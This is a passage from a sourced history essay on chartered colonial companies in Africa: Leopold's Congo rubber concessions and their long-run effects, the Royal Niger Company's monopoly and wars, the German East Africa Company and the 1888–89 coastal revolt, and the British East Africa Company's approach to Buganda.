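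By January 1895 Leopold's government had signed a treaty to hand the Congo over to Belgium immediately. The Belgian government put the treaty to parliament in February, but the transfer did not go ahead. In June ministers asked the Chambre des Représentants for two more credits, the larger for 5,287,415 francs. Parliament approved the money, so ten years after the Berlin Conference the private state still relied partly on Belgian taxpayers.

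Belgian banks were also involved. In *Belgian financial elites and destructive entrepreneurship in King Leopold's Congo free state*, Deloof (2026) traced directors who sat on the boards of both Congo companies and banks listed in Brussels. He found that the financial establishment was crucial to the large ventures from the start, which contradicts the view that a few rogue financiers drove business in the Congo. The finding applies to ventures that needed a lot of capital, whereas the rubber trade that got Leopold out of debt needed hardly any.

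### Vacant land and forced rubber

The Congo's rubber came from wild vines in the forest. Demand for it rose sharply in the 1890s because of the new pneumatic tyre, but under free trade any merchant could have bought it from the villagers who gathered it. Leopold dealt with this by declaring, in 1891 and 1892, that the land and any raw materials found on it belonged to the state (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). The justification was that the land was vacant because nobody lived or farmed there, although Congolese communities used these forests all the time.

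The decrees let Leopold keep free trade in name while taking away most of the goods to be traded. Merchants could still travel up the river, but villagers in the state's forests no longer had the right to sell them rubber. Leopold set aside one area for himself as a crown domain. Parts of the rest went to concession companies, and some districts, including the Kasai region until 1902, stayed open to other traders.

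The two largest rubber concessions dated from 1892. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (ABIR) received the basins of the Maringa and Lopori rivers for 30 years, and the Anversoise, named after Antwerp, received the Mongala basin for 50 years. Their contracts covered rubber, gum copal and other forest products on state land. ABIR's contract also entitled it to help from the local district commissioner.

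The state's official share was only 2% of the companies' profits, but Leopold was also a majority stakeholder in both firms, according to Lowes and Montero. So he could use his powers as ruler to supply them with land and labour, and collect most of the benefit as an investor.

Labour was the main cost of collecting rubber, so the companies took it as a tax. One or two European agents ran each post, and their pay depended on how much rubber came in. They counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Around Baringa, in ABIR's territory, collecting this much took about ten days out of every fourteen. The villages also had to feed the post.

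The companies enforced the quotas with their own armed sentries, usually recruited from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. A new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles and another 65 to 100 with simpler guns in the villages. Lowes and Montero cite records showing that one ABIR post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903. If a village missed its quota, the sentries might flog or kill people or hold their families hostage. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 around a single post in July 1902. Soldiers had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used, a rule meant to discourage waste. When villagers resisted, the sentries could call in the Force Publique.

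ABIR and the Anversoise were only concession companies, but the state let them tax and imprison people and run private armies.

The system was extremely profitable. Leopold had needed help from the Belgian treasury as late as 1895, but he became one of the richest men in Europe. France copied the concessions in its own part of the Congo from 1899. The profits depended on exhausting the rubber vines and the people who tapped them. Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, and hunger left villagers more vulnerable to sleeping sickness. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. That figure includes deaths from famine and disease and covers a longer period than Leopold's rule.

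By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the rubber in the upper Congo basin. They left in 1906, under growing criticism in Europe, and Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908.

### Measuring the damage a century later

To test whether the concessions had made the area poorer in the long run, Lowes and Montero compared villages on either side of the concession borders. A simple comparison with the rest of the country would not have settled the question, because companies might have chosen places that were already different. Europeans had mapped little of the interior when Leopold granted the concessions, so the contracts defined them by river basins. As far as the surviving data show, villages on either side of a basin's edge had much the same climate, soil and precolonial history.

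The economists used household surveys from 2007 and 2014. For each outcome, they fitted one line to the villages inside the concessions and another to those outside, relating the outcome to distance from the border and giving more weight to the nearest villages. The gap between the two lines at the border is their estimate of the concessions' effect. They calculated it first for villages within roughly 40 to 65 km of the border, depending on the outcome, and then for those within 100 km.

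| Difference just inside the concessions | Narrow band | 100 km band |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Share of people who can read | −19 percentage points | −15 percentage points |
| Wealth score (natural logarithm) | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| Women's height for age | −11 percentiles | −9 percentiles |
| Children's height for age | −9 percentiles | −8.5 percentiles |

These differences are large for a region where the average person surveyed had about five years of schooling, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for education in the wider band runs from about 0.15 to 2.6 fewer years. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because it was the same for every outcome and the results held when Lowes and Montero left out the villages closest to the border.

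River basins might have some effect of their own, so Lowes and Montero repeated the analysis for the country's other major basins and found smaller gaps in most of them. Migration is harder to rule out. If the healthiest or most capable people fled the rubber quotas and settled just across the border, their descendants would make the outside villages look better. No data exist on how many did so, but Lowes and Montero calculate that migration would have had to be very high to explain the whole gap.

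The comparison is also between two parts of Leopold's state. People just outside the concessions lived under the same king and army, so the estimates measure the extra harm from company rule and may miss much of the damage the Free State did everywhere.

Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the old Anversoise border, to find out why the effect lasted. The town was founded after the rubber period, so every family had come from elsewhere, and the economists could compare people by where their ancestors had lived. Chiefs in villages inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. They also did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. During the rubber years, the companies had killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas, and head sentries had taken over much of the chiefs' authority.

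However, people with roots in the concession reported more trust in others and shared more money in an experiment. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers learned to depend on each other because their chiefs did so little for them, though their evidence for this link is only correlational.

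## The Royal Niger Company's river monopoly and its wars

Leopold got control of the Congo's rubber by decreeing that the forests belonged to his state. George Goldie could not do the same on the Niger, where his charter promised foreign merchants equal access to markets. He still shut most of them out, largely through customs rules, and African traders from the coast suffered most.

Goldie was an unlikely founder of a government. He came from a rich Isle of Man family that had made much of its money from smuggling. He trained as an army engineer, inherited a fortune and left for Egypt without resigning his commission. After three years in the Sudan with an Arab mistress, he ran away to Paris with the family governess, and the Prussian siege of 1870 trapped them there for four months. They married in 1871. In 1875, when Goldie was nearly thirty and had no career, his eldest brother's father-in-law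 asked the family to rescue a failing Niger trading firm, Holland Jacques. The family bought it and put Goldie in charge.

Goldie destroyed his papers and threatened to haunt his children if they helped a biographer. Flint relied instead on Foreign Office files, which the government opened in 1952, and on letters between Goldie and his Liverpool rivals. These sources are excellent on Goldie's dealings with ministers and competitors, but Africans appear in them mostly through British reports. Ingimundarson (2023) argues that histories of the company have neglected the Africans who worked for it, traded with it and fought it.

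### Buying out the competition

European firms came to the Niger for palm oil, which British factories made into soap, and for ivory and shea butter, a vegetable fat from farther north. In 1878 they exported goods worth £309,100. But the three main British companies had opened posts at the same places along the river and were bidding against each other at each one, so Goldie decided that they had to merge.

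In November 1879 the firms formed the United African Company. Each firm handed over its ships, stations and goods, but no cash, in return for shares. Miller Brothers of Glasgow got 5,400, Goldie's family 4,400 and the owners of the West African Company 4,320. James Pinnock, a Liverpool trader, got 960. The rules stopped shareholders from trading on the Niger for themselves and protected the directors from removal for seven years. Goldie had seen the river only once and his family held a minority of the shares, but he led the new company from the start.

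If the merged company used its new bargaining power to pay Africans less, other buyers would come to the river and offer more. French traders did so almost at once, and by 1882 they had 17 floating stations on the lower Niger. Goldie responded by raising the prices he paid by a quarter and opening more stations. He also lent the company his own money so it could keep trading at a loss. Two small French firms had given up by June 1884. The largest held out until just before the Berlin Conference, when it accepted £60,000 in shares and two seats on the board.

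While Goldie was driving out the French, his chief agent, David McIntosh, was collecting treaties. As British vice-consul, McIntosh was supposed to help Hewett sign up chiefs for Britain. But when Hewett arrived, he found McIntosh had already signed many of them up for the company. Hewett had to add a clause to the British treaties saying that the company's agreements would regulate trade.

By 1889 the company had 209 treaties with chiefs between the sea and Lokoja, and paid them £1,284 a year in subsidies. Some had expected a better bargain. The Attah of Idah, a ruler on the lower river, complained that he had hoped to "become fat" but had instead "shrunk up and become dry".

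The Attah was speaking to Major Claude Macdonald, an army officer whom the British government sent to inspect the company in 1889. Macdonald found that most chiefs on the lower Niger agreed they had signed the treaties. The main exception was the king of Onitsha, an important palm-oil town, which the company had been blockading since 1885. In the Muslim emirates on the Benue, he concluded that the company had obtained all its claims to political power improperly. One interpreter admitted that he had not dared to tell an emir that the emir was giving up the right to govern.

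Macdonald had reason to be lenient, because another European power might take over any British claim he rejected. This makes his findings against the company more convincing than those in its favour.

Nupe was the most doubtful case. Its emir, Maliki, had signed only a trade agreement in 1885. Goldie had also sent the explorer Joseph Thomson to the rulers of Sokoto and Gandu, the two heads of the Fulani empire to which Nupe belonged. Gandu's treaty granted the company both banks of the Niger. When Macdonald read this treaty to Maliki, the emir asked whether Queen Victoria would hand Lagos to the French without telling the people who lived there. Macdonald still decided that the treaty was genuine and that the company was the legal ruler of Nupe.

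### A monopoly made of regulations

Within days of receiving the charter, Goldie's board issued customs rules without showing them to the Foreign Office. Every vessel had to stop at Akassa, the company's port at the mouth of the Niger, and pay import duties. Merchants who wanted to go above Lokoja had to pay a second set. They also owed export duties. A trader needed a £100 licence, and another £100 licence to deal in spirits, the usual payment for palm oil. The Foreign Office later made Goldie cut the price of the first licence to £50.

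Foreign merchants could trade only at listed ports, where the company already had stations. The company claimed the land on both banks at these ports and refused to sell any for wharves or warehouses, so its rivals could not unload without its help. Large Liverpool firms could pay the fees, but small African traders usually bartered and had no British coins, and few could produce the invoices in English that the customs officers demanded. Goldie told the foreign secretary that the licence would either make such traders contribute to the revenue or exclude them.

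The charter tied these duties to the costs of government and of the treaties, so Goldie had a strong interest in counting as much spending as possible as a cost of government.

For 1887 Goldie reported £8,369 of administrative spending, £38,595 of commercial spending and £78,238 that served both purposes. The same steamers carried palm oil and soldiers, and the same agents bought produce and judged court cases. Goldie charged half of the joint spending to government. He thought the true share was closer to 70%, because a company that only traded could manage with a third of the steamers and a tenth of the staff. The table shows the effect of this choice, with a hypothetical 25% share for comparison.

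| Joint spending charged to government | Total cost of government | Result, with revenue of £42,396 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £27,900 | £14,500 surplus |
| 50%, as in Goldie's accounts | £47,500 | £5,100 deficit |
| 70%, as Goldie preferred | £63,100 | £20,700 deficit |

If the company had shown a surplus, it would have been breaking the rules and would have had to lower its duties. Macdonald thought Goldie had charged too much for the steamers but not for the stations, and admitted that any division of the stations' costs was arbitrary. The Foreign Office was even less strict about the treaties. Goldie claimed to have spent £388,309 on them, and officials let the company collect £12,500 a year as interest on £250,000 of this, although nobody had inspected its books.

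Goldie also used duties to protect particular products. Palm kernels cost about £4 a ton on the Niger and £6 elsewhere in West Africa, so he expected specialist traders to come for them. He raised the export duty from twopence to two shillings a hundredweight, or £2 a ton, which almost exactly offset the price difference. He admitted to Percy Anderson, the head of the Foreign Office's African department, that the company "plays a sort of game of backgammon with the duties".

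The company backed its rules with force. In 1885, before it had a charter, its men beat up a Liverpool firm's agent who was trying to trade in Nupe. In 1888 it deported Jacob Hoenigsberg, a German merchant who had told the emir that the company claimed to own his country. Germany's protests about the deportation and the duties led to Macdonald's inspection.

Macdonald found a well-drilled force of 424 men, only five of them European. About once a month, some of the men went out to punish a town, usually on the lower river. If the inhabitants did not pay a fine, the soldiers burned their houses and killed any animals left behind.

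He was more critical of the courts, which gave company employees very light sentences for killing Africans. He knew about the worst case but left it out. A company employee named Zweifel had shot dead a labourer from Sierra Leone who refused to go farther upriver. William Wallace, a senior official, then ordered soldiers to fire on the other labourers, killing six and wounding twenty-eight. Goldie said the company's chief justice, who was also one of its directors, had cleared both men. But the judge soon resigned and gave the governor of Lagos an account that supported the labourers' story. Neither Zweifel nor Wallace stood trial, and Wallace later received a knighthood.

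Macdonald's most important recommendation was to let Africans from the neighbouring coast trade on the Niger without paying duties or buying licences. This would have ended the monopoly. But France was again advancing towards the middle Niger, and the Foreign Office shelved the proposal because it needed Goldie to make treaties there before the French did. In 1892 Anderson told the new foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, that the company had ways of discouraging rivals, but that the opposition this caused was "a detail" because Britain now had secure possession of the region.

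### What competition cost

The Liverpool merchants had meanwhile tried to break the monopoly themselves. Their African Association sent ships to the Niger from 1890, paid the fees and traded at a loss. Flint's customs figures show that the company's competitors paid about 8% of the duties in 1890 and 19% in 1892. The company's working profit, normally about £60,000 a year, fell to £51,891 in 1891 and £43,167 in 1892.

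Goldie used the powers of a government to fight this price war. He banned spirits above Abutshi, a station on the lower river, which made it hard for his rivals to buy palm oil there and pleased the Protestant missionaries. He doubled the export duty on palm oil and raised the one on kernels, supposedly to pay for action against slave raiding in the north, where only the company traded.

In June 1893 the African Association agreed to leave the Niger. Goldie paid for its property there with £7,500 in debentures and 5,033 new shares, equivalent to about a tenth of the company's future profits. In return for his promise to stay out of the Oil Rivers, the Association also agreed to stop criticising him in public. He had already won over the shipping companies, among his most effective opponents, with a favourable freight contract.

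### The Brassmen's markets

This settlement left the people of Nembe, whom Europeans called the Brassmen, without European allies. They lived in mangrove swamps near the mouth of the Niger, where yams and cassava would not grow, and they bought their food with the profits of trade. After Britain persuaded them to stop selling slaves, they turned to palm oil, which they bought inland and sold to Liverpool merchants on the coast. They had opened markets up the river as far as Onitsha.

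In 1876 King Ockiah and other Brass chiefs told the Foreign Office that Brass's palm oil shipments had fallen from 4,500–5,000 tons a year to less than 1,500 after British firms moved into these markets. "If we cannot trade we must starve," they wrote. They asked Britain to leave them the markets between the coast and Onitsha.

The Brassmen also wanted a monopoly. They had pressed riverside villages to sell only to them and armed their allies there with cannon and rifles to attack British steamers. Many villagers had welcomed other buyers. But Brass depended on the trade for food, whereas Goldie's shareholders were only protecting their profits.

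Under the charter, the Brassmen became foreigners in their own markets and had to buy licences and pay duties. Macdonald noticed that the company's courts still treated them as natives when they committed crimes, because natives received heavier sentences. In 1889 their king, Frederick William Koko, told him that Brass wanted to be a British colony rather than live under the company. Two years later Britain placed the coast under a separate administration run by Macdonald. The boundary left the company in control of Oguta Lake, which was on the Brassmen's back route to the Niger.

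The Brassmen survived for a while by smuggling, with secret help from Liverpool merchants. Brass's exports rose from £65,500 in 1891–92 to £104,000 the following year, mostly because of smuggled goods. The merchants had also been urging the Brassmen to be patient and encouraging them to hope for British help. After the merchants made peace with Goldie in 1893, the Brassmen had little reason to keep waiting.

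King Koko attacked Akassa before dawn on 29 January 1895. According to Africa Is Country's *Who sold Nigeria to the British for £865k in 1899?* (2014), more than a thousand men captured the company's headquarters, along with ammunition, a Maxim gun and about sixty hostages. Koko offered to free the hostages if his people could choose their own trading partners. The British refused to negotiate, and Koko had forty of the hostages killed. These figures come from a popular account and are uncertain. The account also describes the hostages as white, which is very unlikely, since most of the company's workers were African.

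On 20 February the Royal Navy attacked Brass and burned it to the ground as punishment for a revolt against the company's customs rules. Many of its people died in the attack, and smallpox killed others.

The government then sent Sir John Kirk, a former consul at Zanzibar, to investigate. He concluded that the rules made it practically impossible for the Brassmen to trade legally on the Niger. Five years before the raid, Macdonald had recommended exempting them from the rules.

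### The war of 1897

Nupe was a far more dangerous opponent than Brass, partly because European traders had armed it. Masaba, its emir until 1873, had welcomed British merchants because they would sell him guns for ivory and shea butter. By 1871 he had eight cannon, and the core of his army was 2,000 horsemen with European rifles. Goldie's company later took over this trade. In 1887 it raised its yearly payment to the emir from £400 to £2,000 to calm him after Hoenigsberg's revelations.

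The company had almost no power in Nupe away from the water. When Macdonald visited Lokoja, supposedly its northern headquarters, he found no soldiers there. Goldie expected to have to fight the Fulani emirates eventually. When the Foreign Office capped the company's revenue at £90,000 a year for 1894 and 1895, he kept the right to ask for more if war came.

He already knew how to divide Nupe's army. Bida, the capital, lies north of the Niger, and the emir's cavalry crossed the river on ferries run by the Kede people. In 1882 the Kede rebelled and seized the canoes, stranding the emir on his own side. That time the company rescued him. Its agents loaded a steamer with rifles, three cannon and a Gatling gun, scattered the Kede canoes and, with a French ship, carried his horsemen over the river to defeat the rebels.

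In 1897 the Kede rose again, and this time Goldie sided with them. With the company's armed steamers on the river, Nupe troops on the south bank could not get back to defend Bida. Goldie also exploited a rivalry within the ruling family between the emir, Abubakar, and a senior prince, Muhammadu.

Even so, Goldie's small force came close to defeat on the first day outside Bida and won only on the second, with its artillery. Goldie's army training had made him particularly interested in guns, and he had been stocking the company's arsenals with them for years. Abubakar fled, and Goldie made Muhammadu the new emir, who signed the treaty with the company. In February Goldie marched on Ilorin, another Muslim emirate to the south-west, bombarded it too, and forced its ruler to submit.

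The company could win these battles but could not afford to occupy the country afterwards. In 1889 its small force already cost £17,700 a year in pay, of which the five European officers received £10,000. The company also needed its troops on the lower Niger, where it did most of its trade. After the campaign Goldie left the emirs to govern.

He had worked out a justification for this long before. In November 1886 he told the foreign secretary that the company would directly govern only foreigners. Africans would stay under their own rulers and laws, except when they dealt with foreigners or when the company considered a custom especially barbarous. It would not suppress slavery by force, because it lacked the power.

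Flint regards this letter as the beginning of indirect rule, the later British policy of governing colonies through African rulers. He also says that the idea came from the company's shortage of men and money, and that Goldie was trying to excuse a very thin administration. Macdonald rejected the policy for the coast. He pointed out that human sacrifice and the killing of twins were native institutions too, and thought a government with enough revenue should stop them.

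The arrangement in Nupe soon failed. Once the company's army had gone, Abubakar returned and drove Muhammadu out of Bida. In 1901, after the company had lost its charter, British government troops under Frederick Lugard took the city again and Muhammadu regained his throne.

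## The German East Africa Company and the coastal revolt of 1888–89

Carl Peters had no trade in East Africa when he set out to found a colony there in 1884, whereas George Goldie had controlled most of the Niger's palm-oil trade before he received a charter. Peters was 28, had a doctorate, and led the Society for German Colonization, a political club in Berlin that any German could join for a small yearly fee.

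Kurtze (1913), in *Die Deutsch-Ostafrikanische Gesellschaft*, used the company's files to describe how the club chose its colony. The committee first favoured Argentina and then the highlands behind Mossamedes, in Angola. When the German government declined to support the Angolan plan, the committee switched to Usagara, a district inland from Zanzibar. The larger subscribers had approved Angola, but a lawyer advised that they still had to pay despite the change. The fund came to about 65,000 marks, or £3,200, roughly a twentieth of the new money that Goldie had raised in 1882.

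### Treaties in German

Peters travelled with the lawyer Karl Jühlke and Count Pfeil, who had suggested Usagara. In November and December 1884 they made twelve treaties with ten chiefs in Usagara and the neighbouring districts of Nguru, Useguha and Ukami.

Kurtze prints several of the treaties. On 23 November Mafungu Biniani, the sultan of Nguru, ceded his state supremacy in the same language of German constitutional law that the sultan of Usagara accepted the following month. He also gave Peters's society private ownership of his land. The society could put farms, roads and mines wherever it liked, and it alone could bring in colonists. In return it promised to protect Mafungu as far as it was able, to respect the property he kept for himself, and to pay him a yearly rent in cattle and trade goods. The treaty did not state the amount, which the two men had agreed orally.

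The next evening Mafungu signed a second treaty because, according to its text, he felt the need for a closer bond with Peters, his blood brother. In it he recognised the society as the sole overlord of himself and his people, and promised it labour and military service. He would have had no reason to do this if he had really surrendered his country the day before. The second treaty reads more like a further step in a personal alliance, and Mafungu may well have seen both treaties that way.

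Peters wrote the treaties in German, and an interpreter named Ramassan explained them and vouched for his own translation. Several of the other African witnesses were servants, and one was his brother. Mafungu could have understood the blood brotherhood, the presents and the promise of help against his enemies, but he had no way of knowing what German constitutional law included. Even Jühlke conceded, according to Akarinohon's *Carl Peters*, that "the natives were probably not clear as to the significance of the treaties".

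According to *Europe and Africa*, the chiefs were also willing to swear that Barghash, the sultan of Zanzibar, had no sovereignty over them. Peters needed this statement because he was asking the emperor to protect land that belonged to no other recognised state.

Carl Peters returned to Germany in early February 1885. Bismarck waited until the Berlin Conference had closed, and the emperor signed the letter of protection the next day, 27 February. Newspapers close to Bismarck ignored the news until the official gazette published the text on 3 March. Kurtze thinks Bismarck did not want to offend the powers that had just agreed on free trade in the region.

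Barghash protested to the emperor in April and sent troops to Usagara and Kilimanjaro. Bismarck responded by sending a naval squadron to support the company, which had received its charter less than six months earlier. The squadron reached Zanzibar on 7 August, and a week later Barghash recognised the German protectorate.

### A colony without a port

Kurtze lists eighteen expeditions between 1884 and 1886. Nearly all went to claim more land, as far away as the Somali coast and the Comoro Islands. Only a few set up stations, including one at Sima in Usagara and another at Korogwe on the Pangani River. Germany later gave up most of the outlying claims to Britain, France and Italy.

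Kurtze nevertheless considered the expeditions the company's great achievement. He argued that a private company, "without a conscience in international law", could gamble on territory as no government could, because its failures did not endanger the whole nation. Although he admired the company, he candidly described what it did for Bismarck.

In November 1886 Britain and Germany divided the mainland between them and left the sultan a strip of coast ten nautical miles deep. The company now had a recognised claim to a large territory inland, but the sultan held every port and collected the customs duties.

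The company was also short of money. *Europe and Africa* credits it with 3,000,000 marks at its foundation, which is hard to reconcile with the files Kurtze used. The company spent much of its first three years reorganising itself to attract capital. Karl von der Heydt, a banker from Elberfeld, joined the directors in July 1885 and wanted to replace the club's patriotic small investors with rich ones. The company offered to buy out the small shareholders at up to 120% of what they had paid. Few accepted, so a year later it offered up to 150% to anyone who held less than 10,000 marks' worth of shares.

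Large investors still held back until the Seehandlung, the Prussian state bank, invested 500,000 marks. Peters believed that Bismarck had also spoken up for the company. In March 1887 the king of Prussia granted it corporate status, and businessmen gradually took control from the enthusiasts. Bismarck had wanted merchants to carry the risk of colonization, but the Prussian state now carried part of it as a shareholder.

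### The lease of the coast

Peters moved to Zanzibar in May 1887 to run the company's affairs and negotiate for the ports. On 28 April 1888 Khalifa, who had succeeded Barghash as sultan, leased the company his coast south of the Umba River for 50 years. Gustav Michahelles, the German consul-general, signed on the company's behalf. The company could appoint officials, make laws, run courts and collect taxes, but it had to govern in the sultan's name and under his flag. In the first year it owed him all the customs revenue, minus up to 170,000 rupees for expenses and a 5% commission.

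Ernst Vohsen, who had taken over from Peters, issued three orders on the day the lease came into force, 16 August. Kurtze reprints them:

- Merchants could ship goods only from thirteen named ports, and the company could seize any vessel without the right papers as a smuggler.
- A German district chief would hear court cases on Tuesday and Saturday afternoons. The wali, the sultan's governor in the town, would sit beside him as an assistant.
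- Everyone who owned land or a house had six months to register it and prove their title. The registry would open for one hour each morning, and anything unregistered would count as public property.

The lease gave the company the right to take over unoccupied land, so the third order threatened anyone who had inherited a field without a deed. The company also put the sultan's officials and soldiers under its own command and cut their pay. This made enemies of the people who had kept order for the sultan, and the company had very few men of its own.

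The first serious clash was at Pangani, a port near the northern end of the leased coast. Emil von Zelewski, the company's district chief, insisted on raising its flag over the town. On 19 August the Germans forced their way into the women's quarters of the governor's house, desecrated a mosque, released the town's prisoners and destroyed the governor's flagstaff. Michahelles later called Zelewski probably the most hated person on the coast. A poem about the revolt, quoted on the history site Executed Today, contrasts the Germans' flag with "the flag of Islam" and describes them arriving in Pangani "full of wrath".

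By late September the whole coast was in revolt. The rebels drove the Germans out of Pangani, Lindi and Mikindani and killed those at Kilwa. The company kept only Bagamoyo and Dar es Salaam, and according to Bührer (2013), in *Ein Forschungsreisender als Notbehelf*, only because a German cruiser squadron was there to defend them. Bagamoyo was the richest port on the coast, with more than twice the customs receipts of Kilwa, the next richest. Fabian (2019) writes in *The Particularities of Place* that the longest and most violent fighting took place at Bagamoyo.

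### Whose revolt was it?

The Germans called the rising the "Arab revolt" and described it as slave traders defending their business against a civilising power. This was partly true, since Arab merchants did fear for their trade in slaves and ivory. Abushiri bin Salim, the best-known rebel leader, owned a slave plantation near Pangani. His father was Arab, though his mother was Oromo, from the Horn of Africa. Bührer describes him as a former slave trader who had also commanded irregular troops for the sultan.

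Slaves joined the rising too. In *Feasts and Riot*, Glassman (1995) looks for the causes in conflicts that had divided the Swahili towns for decades before the Germans arrived. People fought over who could take part in the institutions that gave a townsman his standing. On the sugar plantations of the northern coast, slaves wanted to be accepted as members of Swahili society, and their owners tried to keep them out. A large slave revolt had broken out there in 1873.

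The townspeople also resented the sultans of Zanzibar, an Omani dynasty whose officials and soldiers had gradually tightened their hold on the coast. Many tolerated the Germans as long as they seemed to be the sultan's rivals. The lease made the Germans his agents, and people who had worked with them turned against both them and the sultan.

According to Bührer, who relies on Glassman here, officials and merchants whose positions the company threatened began the revolt, but leaders from the hinterland soon took it over because they wanted to throw off the sultan's rule and control more of the caravan trade. Peasants, slaves, poorer townspeople and even the sultan's own soldiers followed them. Bwana Heri of Saadani, a port between Pangani and Bagamoyo, was one of the most powerful leaders, and his authority reached far inland.

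Glassman's account is more convincing than the official one, which blamed a conspiracy of slave traders. Such a conspiracy could explain the merchants' hostility, but not why slaves fought alongside them or why the sultan's administration collapsed at the same time as the company's. Glassman's explanation fits the northern towns best. In the south, Yao warriors from the interior took a leading part, and they had less at stake in a quarrel over who counted as a townsman.

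### Bismarck's hired army

The German government did not want to send regular troops. The navy joined the British in blockading the coast to cut off supplies to the rebels, but the Admiralty insisted that its landing parties could not operate beyond the range of their ships' guns. Count Waldersee, the chief of the general staff, recommended hiring foreign mercenaries but admitted he had no idea where to find them. Bührer argues that mercenaries appealed to the government mainly because it could deny responsibility for what they did.

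Members of the Reichstag raised the question of responsibility when Bismarck asked them for money in January 1889. Ludwig Windthorst, of the Catholic Centre Party, said that Bismarck would have to take full responsibility. Bismarck replied that he had poor communications with East Africa, that the troops would answer only to their commander, and that the company still held its charter. Eugen Richter, a left-wing liberal, imagined Bismarck asking whether he was supposed to have a telephone line to East Africa. The Reichstag still voted 2 million marks, under a law whose stated aims were to fight the slave trade and protect German interests.

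The commander was Hermann Wissmann, an army officer and explorer who had crossed central Africa and then spent five years working for Leopold II in the Congo. He knew some of the people he was about to fight, including Bwana Heri, who had taken him in when he arrived exhausted in Saadani at the end of his first crossing.

Wissmann's force consisted of about 80 Germans and 872 Africans. Some 600 of the Africans were "Sudanese", many of them veterans of Anglo-Egyptian regiments whom he had hired in Egypt. Another 100 came from Portuguese Mozambique, and the Germans called them "Zulu", though their connection with the Zulus of South Africa was guesswork. All the men had contracts with Wissmann personally, and the Africans had not agreed to serve under German military discipline.

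Bismarck's instructions of 12 February, which Kurtze prints in part, left the company's rights under the lease intact. Wissmann could demand changes to any company order that seemed likely to stir up the population, and he could have company officials removed in an emergency. He was not to interfere with the customs or go farther inland than he could march and return in a day.

Wissmann largely ignored the limits placed on him. He pulled down the company's flag at Bagamoyo and raised the imperial war flag, which infuriated Bismarck, who wanted to keep national symbols out of the war. He later pursued Abushiri deep into the interior, and he could not account for much of the money he spent. In May 1890 Leo von Caprivi, Bismarck's successor, told the Reichstag that nobody really knew whose troops these were. The following year the government turned them into a regular colonial force and took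 over the territory from the company.

The fighting went well for Wissmann from the start. African informants told him that Abushiri had gathered 6,000 to 8,000 men in a fortified camp outside Bagamoyo, and he stormed it on 8 May 1889. His officers lost control of their soldiers during the attack and allowed the "Zulu" to massacre prisoners. In June and July Wissmann and the navy retook the northern ports, including Saadani.

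Bwana Heri held out much longer by moving constantly and avoiding open battle. Wissmann hired local fighters with presents and the promise of plunder, and sent them to find Heri and destroy hostile villages. After months, hunger forced Heri to negotiate in April 1890. Wissmann spared him because Heri still had a large following and could be useful to the Germans. The southern ports fell the next month with little resistance, but Machemba, a Yao chief on the Makonde plateau, beat back several German expeditions before making peace in 1891.

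Abushiri lost most of his supporters after the defeat at Bagamoyo. Wissmann hunted him as far as Mpwapwa, more than 200 kilometres from the sea, and on 7 December 1889 a local headman handed him over. Abushiri offered to fight for Wissmann as a mercenary, but the Germans sentenced him to death under martial law and hanged him at Pangani in mid-December.

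## The Imperial British East Africa Company and the struggle over Uganda

The German government had to rescue the German company from a revolt. The Imperial British East Africa Company, which operated to the north, got the British government to step in by announcing that it could not afford to stay in Uganda.

### Mackinnon and his investors

William Mackinnon, the company's founder, was a Scottish shipowner whose steamers began carrying mail between Aden and Zanzibar in 1873. He won the confidence of Sultan Barghash, according to the archive catalogue AIM25, and in 1878 he negotiated a lease of 1,150 miles of the sultan's coast and the country behind it as far as the Congo. SOAS Library's *Imperial British East Africa Company* puts the area at 590,000 square miles, including everything that later became German East Africa. The British government refused to approve the lease. In 1888, with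 the Germans established to the south, it chartered Mackinnon's company to run the British share of the coast under a new grant from Zanzibar.

Some of Mackinnon's investors were exporters looking for customers, and others came from the anti-slavery movement. One director was Sir John Kirk, who had pressed Barghash to ban the slave trade and would later investigate the revolt at Brass. Mackinnon himself was a devout Presbyterian whose ships stood to carry any new trade. He and his friends had helped pay for Stanley's expedition of 1887–89 to rescue Emin Pasha, the governor of Egypt's southernmost province, after a rising in the Sudan had cut him off. Nickens (1967), in *East Africa and Great Britain, 1875-1890*, traces the company's founders to the board behind that expedition.

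Mackinnon's company started with about £250,000 for a territory of roughly 250,000 square miles. George Goldie had raised much less new money on the Niger, but he already had a large trade in palm oil. Mackinnon's company had no similar trade, and the sultan kept his existing customs income, so the company could profit only if trade on the coast grew. Nickens argues that it was undercapitalised from the beginning and ruined itself in its first year by pushing inland towards the Great Lakes.

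### Why the government wanted Uganda

Buganda, a kingdom in what is now central Uganda, lies on the north-western shore of Lake Victoria, close to where the White Nile leaves the lake. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, did not want another European power to control the river on which British-occupied Egypt depended. In early 1890 the German colonialist Carl Peters reached Buganda and obtained a treaty from its king. In July of that year, Germany gave up its claim in a general settlement with Britain.

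The settlement put Uganda in a British "sphere of influence". According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere, a radical Liberal MP, later told the Commons this meant that the Germans had promised not to set up a protectorate there, but that Britain had acquired no rights in the country and no responsibilities towards it. For Britain to get any rights, somebody had to go to Buganda and make a treaty.

Salisbury left this to the company, and Galbraith again gives cost as the reason, according to the bookseller Alibris's summary of his *Mackinnon and East Africa*. The company's secretary, P. L. McDermott, wrote in June 1892 that it had gone to Uganda only because of public opinion and "great external pressure", according to the SOAS Library catalogue. McDermott was defending the decision to leave, so he had a motive to play down the directors' ambitions. But the company had little commercial reason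 to go there, since porters had to carry everything to and from the coast. Labouchere put the cost of sending goods up at £300 a ton.

### Lugard and the parties of Buganda

Anglican missionaries from the Church Missionary Society reached Buganda in 1877, and the White Fathers, a French Catholic order, arrived in 1879. Traders from the coast had already brought Islam. All three faiths won converts among the pages at the royal court, who later became chiefs and commanders. Mwanga became kabaka, or king, in 1884 and killed about a hundred people, most of them Christians, in a persecution two years later. In 1888 his Christian and Muslim guards overthrew him. The Muslims then drove out the Christians, who joined forces with Mwanga and fought to restore him.

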